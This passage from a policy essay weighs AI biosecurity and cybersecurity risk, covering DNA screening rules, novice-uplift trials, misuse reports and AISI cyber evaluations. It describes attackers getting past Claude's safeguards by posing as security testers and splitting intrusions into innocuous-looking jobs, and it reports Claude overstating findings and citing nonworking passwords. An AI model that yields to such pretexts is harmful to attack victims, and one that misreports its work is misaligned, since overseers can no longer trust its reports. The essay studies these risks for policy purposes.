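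The framework can miss a gradual rise in risk if analysts always compare a new model with the one before. If ten models in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, every release looks minor, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2022, avoids this. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines, so analysts should state which one they used. They also acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

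### Open research and Dean Ball's doubts

A restriction on open models would also take their benefits from people who mean no harm. Researchers outside the big companies need a model's parameters to study how it works and fails, though Kapoor and colleagues note that some research also requires the training data. A clinic can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to increase competition among companies that build products with AI. They are less hopeful about the market for computer chips, which a few firms would still dominate.

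In early 2024, the American policy writer Dean Ball made a sharper case against regulating models in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He complained that Amodei and other advocates of regulation had published little evidence that AI would help anyone make a biological weapon. He doubted that a language model trained on the internet would add much to what was already online, and cited a RAND experiment in which people's attack plans were no more viable when they had a model's help.

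Ball's main objection was that rules on software are unenforceable, because terrorists will not apply for approval and the capabilities of today's best models soon become common. In late 2023 the French company Mistral released an open model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on standard tests at about a quarter of the size. Ball argued that to keep such tools from every criminal, a government would have to remove models and scientific data from the internet, which would require something like China's Great Firewall.

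Ball instead proposed controls on physical things: mandatory screening of DNA orders, export controls on the machines that make DNA, and identity checks at data centres and at laboratories that customers operate remotely.

In June 2026 Ball and Kapoor signed the open letter on DNA screening. It warns of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode", which is more than Ball would grant in 2024. His signature shows less of a change on policy, since he already supported mandatory screening, and the letter says that support for it "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The letter does not endorse licences or other restrictions on models.

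### Screening synthetic DNA

Laboratories commonly order DNA online by sending a supplier a sequence of letters. The supplier makes the molecule and posts it. In screening, the supplier checks the order for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also verifies that the customer is legitimate and keeps a record so that investigators can trace an order that the sequence check missed.

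Many suppliers already screen voluntarily, and in 2009 some of them formed a consortium to do so. But not all of them check customers thoroughly or keep records, as the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) pointed out in a letter to the White House science office.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has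 verified. It must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's biggest gap is that it does not cover private buyers. A supplier that sells only to companies and individuals without federal grants has little reason to pay for screening. In Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese news report, several American specialists welcome the policy but list other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines, not to the many already in use. She adds that people can alter DNA without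 synthesising it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly.

Deciding which sequences are dangerous is also difficult. A supplier can compare an order with known pathogens, but a new sequence may do the same harm without closely resembling any of them. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote in early October that the federal standard was about to shift from screening sequences by resemblance to screening them by function, and that the promised guidance had not appeared. The November policy gives NIST the job of maintaining a list and an algorithm for identifying dangerous sequences.

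The June letter asks Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory for all suppliers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with biologists, former security officials and the chief executives of two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Companies that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to pay for it too. The AI executives were asking for rules on another industry, although some of them also support rules for their own.

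Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to this effect, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, on 29 January, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The House has a similar bill. Neither had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

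Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that an American law might lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

Mandatory screening of DNA orders is also preventive regulation, but of a different industry. It applies before any harm occurs, and it burdens companies that do not intend the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan count these among the three features that make an intervention extraordinary. Their support for screening is consistent only because they treat the features as a matter of degree, and screening burdens few people. Relatively few people order DNA, and most of their orders raise no concern.

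The difference in burden can determine which measure is worth adopting. Suppose, as before, that screening and the testing law would each cut the chance of a $1 trillion attack by 30%, and that screening costs $200 million a year while the testing law costs $1 billion. Screening is then worth its cost if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,500, and the testing law is worth its cost if that chance is above 1 in 300. A legislature whose average estimate was 1 in 465 would therefore adopt screening and reject the testing law. Once screening was in place, the testing law would prevent less. If the two measures worked independently, it would be worth adding only if the yearly chance of an attack without either measure was above 1 in 210.

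### Layered strategies

Some plans combine defences with limits on AI. RAND published a biosecurity strategy in August 2026 with nine measures, designed for a pandemic at least ten times as severe as COVID-19, which killed about 7 million people by the official count. Steph Guerra, the lead author, explained in a RAND podcast (2026) that the layers described earlier, from restricted access to response, are meant to put obstacles along the attacker's whole path.

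Guerra names three ways AI could make biology more dangerous. It could help people acquire a weapon, get around the controls on materials, or design something that doesn't exist in nature. The last two are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that defences against existing bioterrorism will also be effective against AI-enabled bioterrorism, because a defence works against every attacker only if it keeps up with what the attackers' tools can do.

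Layers of defence are most effective when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently stop half of attackers, one attacker in eight gets through. But if half of the attackers have the skill or the AI help to pass every layer, then half get through, and a fourth layer of the same kind would make no difference. This is a reason to mix very different measures. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology* (2026), a paper by RAND researchers, combines filters on AI tools for biological design with controls on materials and better disease surveillance.

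The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in autumn 2026, also combines the two approaches. It funds work on vaccines, which would help in any outbreak, and on preventing the misuse of AI. But research funding places no legal duty on developers, so the lab does not replace either kind of rule.

### Buying time

Supporters of rules on developers mostly agree that society needs better defences, but they doubt these will be ready in time. DNA screening is among the cheapest and least controversial defences, yet its introduction has been very slow. President Biden's executive order on AI called for action on synthetic DNA in October 2023, and the present policy will not take full effect until October 2027. Even then, it will cover only recipients of federal funding. Vaccine factories and hospital capacity would take longer to build and cost far more.

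Some attacks would also leave defenders little time to respond. Amodei argued that a pathogen spreads on its own while defenders have to organise. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a review of RAND's work, reports that Casey Aveggio and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that biology currently favours the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their optimism from software, where defenders can use a new tool to find and repair flaws in their own software, but finding a weakness in the human immune system does not repair it.

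Other critics think AI will improve too quickly for gradual adaptation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will overturn assumptions about what AI can't do. If that is right, a defence that takes four years to introduce may be obsolete when it arrives. The forecast is highly contested, but slow defences are a concern even if it is wrong.

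Restriction could help by delaying the danger. Suppose an important defence will be ready in three years. If a dangerous capability becomes widely available today, society is exposed for three years. A six-month delay would shorten that exposure by a sixth.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might be useful in the short run, but they think it can gain at most a few months, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones. In cybersecurity that delay could be valuable, since a developer could let software companies and hospitals use a new model to repair flaws before criminals got it. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, so the delay would help only if someone paid for the repairs. In biology it would achieve less, because the defences take years to build.

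They blame the slow progress on the federal government's difficulty passing laws and coordinating agencies. That difficulty makes it tempting to restrict a few companies by executive order, but they would rather repair the normal process. Congress has not yet passed even a screening bill supported by both parties, AI companies and DNA makers, which opponents can cite against this plan. But Congress hasn't passed binding safety rules for AI developers either, so its slowness counts against both plans.

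## How much AI helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon

The case for rules on developers and the case for resilience both depend partly on how much uplift models give, which researchers have started to measure. Nearly all of their public work is about biology, so there is much less evidence on chemical weapons.

### Attacks before AI

The cult Aum Shinrikyo showed that money alone is not enough to carry out a deadly biological attack. In the early 1990s it had hundreds of millions of dollars and thousands of followers, including some trained scientists. It spent years trying and several times released what it believed were deadly agents, but investigators have not linked any deaths to those releases.

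The cult did better with chemical weapons, though it used them poorly. In June 1994 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. In March 1995 it used sarin on the Tokyo subway. According to Transformer, that attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, but could have killed hundreds if the cult had carried it out as first planned.

Whether a good chatbot would have helped Aum's biological programme succeed depends on why the programme failed. If the scientists lacked knowledge, a chatbot might have told them what they were doing wrong, but its advice would have helped less if they failed because they worked in haste and secrecy for a leader who wanted results.

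In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for many years at an Army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one experienced man with a good laboratory succeeded at something a rich organisation had been unable to do.

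These cases suggest that hands-on experience matters more than money, at least in biology. But there are only two of them, and they can't show how much of an expert's experience a novice could get from a chatbot, which an experiment can measure.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind so far. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory,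 with safety training but no teacher.

The tasks were modelled on the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used only a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Success meant completing three core tasks: keeping human cells alive in a dish, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The researchers registered this measure in advance so they could not choose a more favourable one afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

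Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. About 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, and they finished that task roughly six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. But the AI group's members grew less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

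The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and the blind assessment would have made it hard for anyone to bias the result.

### What nine successes can show

Hong and colleagues assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and at those rates about 150 participants would have been enough. Only nine participants across both groups did, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

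The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio between the two groups' success rates. The result is therefore compatible with AI having cut the novices' chances of success to about a quarter or having more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its failure to find a modest benefit is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

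The trial is much better evidence against a large benefit. A rough calculation from the nine successes puts the largest plausible gain at about 7 percentage points, while the planners had allowed for a gain of more than 20. It therefore seems unlikely that mid-2025 models made the work easy for novices with four hours of training in how to use them.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the trial's three core tasks and two others in a statistical model that uses results on each task to inform the estimates for the rest. They estimated that AI made success at a "typical" task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, there is about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered result.

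The pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks would wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of completing them all. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which more than half of the novices could do without it, and did little for the tasks that stopped most of them.

A ratio of 1.4 would still matter if it applied to real attacks. In the earlier worked example, would-be attackers made three attempts a year and one attempt in 20 succeeded, which gave a 14% yearly chance of at least one success. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 20%. Amodei fears a far larger increase, in which AI greatly expands the number of people who can make a serious attempt.

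Nobody knows whether the ratio applies to a real attacker. The participants had a free laboratory stocked with everything they needed, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and work in secret. But he could continue past eight weeks and study between sessions, which the participants could not do.

### The written tests

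Models look far more dangerous on written tests. The best known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models score between 55% and 61%.

Strict scoring helps explain the expert score of 22%. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the person must pick out every true one and no false ones. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each of them correctly 78% of the time. She would get the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). A model that judges each statement correctly 91% of the time would score about 57%. The difference in knowledge may therefore be smaller than the gap between 22% and 57% suggests, though it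 would still be real.

The VCT covers only part of what an attacker would need to know. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, says that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether someone could carry out an attack from beginning to end. It also counts 279 questions in the full test, not 322, so scores from different versions may not be strictly comparable.

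*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices do better on such tests with AI. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Some problems took up to 13 hours. On the VCT, novices scored about 5% with only the internet and 28% with AI, which put them ahead of the experts.

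The paper's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. The share of right answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. This is still a large effect, and the lower bound of the odds ratio's confidence interval (2.63) is well above 1. But the study was small. Ten people with no science background answered the written questions, and 47 others with technical backgrounds did the coding problems.

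AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Every novice had received the published paper on which the problem was based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it provided much of the help novices would otherwise have got from AI. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other sets came from finding the right source quickly. That is useful, but an attacker who already had the right paper would gain less from AI.

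### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

The novices in the two studies used AI models of roughly the same generation. These models helped novices answer questions better than experts did, but did not make them more likely to complete the core laboratory work.

Part of the explanation is that an expert has already done the hardest part of a test question by noticing that the experiment went wrong, working out which details matter, and describing them in the right terms. A novice looking at a cloudy dish may not know that anything is wrong, or may describe it so vaguely that the model has to guess. A picture can show what a beginner doesn't know how to describe, but two-fifths of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image.

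Novices also find it hard to recognise bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed veterans of cold war weapons programmes, describes a paradox of uplift, in which a person who needs a model's help can't tell when that help is wrong.

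Laboratory work also requires every step to go right, while test questions are scored separately. If a procedure has 20 steps and a person gets each one right 90% of the time, he completes it without a mistake only 12% of the time. A model that scored 90% on questions about the steps would look impressive and still leave him likely to fail. If better advice raised his success rate at each step to 95%, he would complete the procedure 36% of the time. Modest improvements in the models could therefore triple his chance of finishing, so the current gap between test scores and laboratory results may not last.

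Many people attributed the trial's result to tacit knowledge, which is learned by doing and hard to write down. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) question that explanation. With colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, they went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which took only reading and reasoning.

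Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original analysis credited 56 people with requesting the correct materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made poor hands-on skill seem to be the problem. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

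The 41% probably overstates what the other participants could have done with good advice, because those who chose correctly may have been more able or more careful to begin with. Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial's results less reassuring. Some novices failed because the 2025 models gave them wrong answers, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

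Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that inexperience does little to prevent misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills, which they think a person can learn alone within weeks, and not expert judgement, which takes years. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an annual competition in engineering organisms.

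The trial supports them on one point, that basic skills are easier to pick up than many people thought. Experts had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which requires sterile technique and a practised eye, but most of the internet group managed it in eight weeks without a teacher. Putting such skills together is still hard, and 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core tasks, even in a well-stocked laboratory. The students in the competition also have teachers and teammates, whom a lone attacker would lack.

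### From laboratory tasks to a weapon

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, reviewed the research available before either novice study and found much of it speculative or unclear about its methods. Peppin and his colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They recommended that researchers study every step of an attack, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, instead of testing only the information a model can provide.

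The laboratory trial does part of what they asked, because it measured what people could do and not just what models could answer. The other steps toward a weapon remain largely unexamined. No public experiment has tested whether AI helps anyone make a dangerous virus, or keep production going long enough to build a weapon. Götting told Transformer that researchers also understand the operational side of an attack less well. Aum's failures on the subway suggest that this stage can also be a serious barrier.

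Part of this gap will be hard to fill, because making the components of a biological weapon to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Anyone who demands direct proof before regulating is therefore asking for an experiment that would probably be illegal. For the same reason, the developers' worst fears cannot be directly refuted.

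Studies of novices may also miss the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the greatest danger could come from someone with more training than a lone novice but less than an army scientist, such as a disaffected graduate student.

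Most of the evidence on trained people comes from AI developers. Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, biologists with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments with the company's Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone. Every plan still contained an error that would have made it fail. Mythos also tended to encourage unworkable ideas, and one evaluator found that it suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure". An expert would catch some of these errors once the experiment started to go wrong, but no published laboratory trial shows how many.

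Peppin and colleagues also wanted more attention to AI models built for biology rather than general-purpose ones. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist, likewise considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to a Greek summary on enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis. He worries more about future models trained directly on genetic data. General-purpose models would still matter if AI agents come to run such specialized tools for their users, as Moulange expects.

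### Documented attempts at misuse

Real cases of misuse could in principle answer questions that experiments can't. Interpreting a case requires asking separately whether the person intended harm, whether they attempted it, and whether AI gave them an ability they would otherwise have lacked.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern biology. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users in these cases were working scientists, and the company does not claim that they meant any harm.

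*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would have tried to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* adds that the work was linked to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians.

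Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on bird flu. Such research can help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but can also show someone how to create one. Classifiers had kept this scientist from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help, mainly in analysing data and designing studies.

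In these cases, the users' intent is unknown, nobody attempted an attack, and the users already had much of the necessary ability. The cases are reasonable evidence that scientists linked to foreign governments use American models for sensitive work, but poor evidence for Amodei's claim about disturbed individuals, who would have the intent to cause harm but lack the ability. A military institute is arguably the more dangerous user because it has laboratories and staff, but it could also manage without Claude most easily.

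Five cases in eight months don't show how common such cases are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found, and a user who runs an open-weight model on his own computer will never appear in a developer's report. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes this figure from the report, along with the company's view of its own models. Anthropic considers its 2025 models "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can no longer give that assurance about its current ones. This admission is partly against the company's commercial interest, though it also advertises how capable the models are.

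In other cases someone attempted an attack, but it is unclear how much AI helped. In January 2025 an American special forces soldier shot himself in a rented truck that blew up outside a Las Vegas hotel, slightly injuring seven people. Police reported that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The case showed that a violent person would use a chatbot to prepare an attack, which some people had doubted. But a soldier with his training may have needed little help, and explosives are much easier to obtain than a pathogen.

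### Results that would change minds

Active Site planned a second trial of novices for 2026, which should yield chat logs, notebooks and surveys, according to *Active Site*, a MATS page advertising research fellowships. No results are public yet, and on 6 November Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory studies of more advanced models as future work.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the first trial before its results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

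They also estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most expected little change if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, with a median forecast of 7% for the AI group.

People who doubt that AI helps novices much should reconsider if a new trial found, for example, that 20% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. An organiser of the first trial, writing for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, also gives a 15-percentage-point gain as an example of a result that would matter. A trial as large as the first would probably detect a gain of that size. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a slightly larger gap, 25% against 5%, the median forecast of a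 major outbreak rose to 0.7%.

That increase, from 0.2% to 0.7%, would cross the threshold for the testing law in the earlier example, which was worth its cost if the yearly chance of a catastrophe of about this size was above 1 in 300, or 0.33%. The comparison is loose because the forecasts include accidents and attacks without AI, which a law on AI models would do little to prevent. Even so, the result of a single trial could plausibly decide the vote of a legislator who went by expected value.

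Only a bigger trial could reassure people who fear that AI helps a lot. At the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, researchers would need more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. They should include people with biology degrees and practised AI users, since novices may be the last to benefit. If such a trial of current models found a difference of no more than a few percentage points in any group, the case for urgent rules against biological misuse would be much weaker. Supporters of those rules could still reply that the next generation of models will be better. They could say this after any trial, so they should state beforehand what result would change their minds.

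## What AI-assisted cyberattacks show so far

Cyberattacks are currently the best test of the argument for preventive rules. Researchers can have a model attack a simulated computer network and count how often it takes control, while nobody can lawfully rehearse a biological attack from beginning to end. Criminals and spies also use general-purpose models in real attacks, which researchers can study. If capable models make serious harm much easier, the effect should already be visible in cyberattacks.

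### Three cases of deliberate misuse

The 2025 break-in described earlier was part of a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The company confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It did not name the victims or estimate the value of what they lost.

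The operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or trying a password. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. If four hours of Claude's work needs ten minutes of a person's attention, one person could in principle supervise 24 attacks at once.

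Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% is the share of the group's work done by AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI added to what the group could do. A state that could hire more hackers might have managed the same attacks without AI, and most of the tools were ordinary open-source software. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

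Uplift is easier to see in Mexico, where one person seems to have done the work of a team. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises an investigation by Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, which found that a single attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. TechRadar reported that AI generated and executed about 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' systems. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter lists and nearly 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million must be records, not individuals. ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, reports that Mexican authorities have denied any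 confirmed breach.

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 targeted more organisations, about 50, but Anthropic describes only three successes in any detail. The group stole hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also showed that it could change a retailer's live systems. Anthropic believes the group's members were Chinese speakers living in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates.

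GTG-10007 also ran automated searches for "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's maker. AI agents took apart the software of network devices, guessed where flaws might be, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in the group's own laboratory. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The students studied computing, and one had been an intern at a security company, but this work used to require experienced specialists.

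Nearly everything public about the two Chinese groups comes from Anthropic. Only Anthropic has the logs, and because it sells Claude for defensive work, it benefits if people believe that the threat is serious and that it catches offenders. Gambit also has a commercial interest in the Mexican case, but it is independent of the developers whose models the attacker used. We can't tell from any of these reports how common such attacks are. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse over a year and analysed, 67.3% had used AI to create malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That percentage covers only users Anthropic caught, and it doesn't measure how many of their attacks succeeded.

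### How large the damage has been

The losses in these cases were serious but well short of mass casualties. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in digital currency from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. That is more than six times the $1 billion figure in SB 53, which makes it harder to say that all damage has stayed below catastrophic levels. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

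The day after the Binance theft, analysts saw no sign that the hackers had used AI, according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). A few days later, Binance said in a preliminary report that they had. As Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* recounts, the hackers lured a developer into a fake job interview and persuaded him to download malicious code. From his computer, they used Binance's internal AI tool to reach the devices of two more engineers, and from there the service that approves withdrawals.

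AI played some part in the Binance theft, but probably not a decisive one. Security experts told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz (*Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*) that North Korea could probably have carried it out without AI. There is also no public evidence that a model ran the attack without meaningful human supervision, as the definition in California's SB 53 requires. The theft passed SB 53's dollar figure, but as far as is known, no attack in which AI made the crucial difference has met the law's full threshold.

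The harm was also repairable. Binance promised to cover every loss and had replenished 98% of the affected assets within two days, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Other companies froze about $3 billion of the stolen money, but the hackers moved $2.4 billion out of reach. Binance could cover its customers' losses only because it was rich enough to do so without first recovering the stolen money.

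Governments have since reported a series of AI-assisted attacks. The European Commission detected one on 22 October and shut down several applications, most of which stayed offline until 19 November, according to Infokava's *AI-enabled hackers hit Canada's government networks, breaching export permit system*. In late November an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, to take services offline. Canada found a breach in its export permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later, but has not identified the attackers.

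These attacks interrupted public services and may have exposed data, and attackers could use the same methods against more dangerous targets. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Italy and Switzerland have warned of autonomous attacks on organisations in their critical infrastructure sectors. A rule that covers only single disasters may also miss much of the damage. If AI helped criminals commit 100 thefts of $100 million each, the total would be $10 billion, yet no single theft would come near SB 53's damage threshold.

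### What simulated attacks measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

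AISI has since tested newer models and harder networks.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
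| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the improvement from three to six. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly finish three of them. The wider trend does not depend on that comparison. No model had completed either of the first two networks before April, and by December two models were reliably completing a network that AISI had designed to be much harder.

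AISI also measures the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Experts time or estimate how long each task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Starting from 16 minutes, the length would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

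Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't tell by how much, because the models succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much computing models may use on each task to keep results comparable over time, so its results understate what an attacker with more computing could do.

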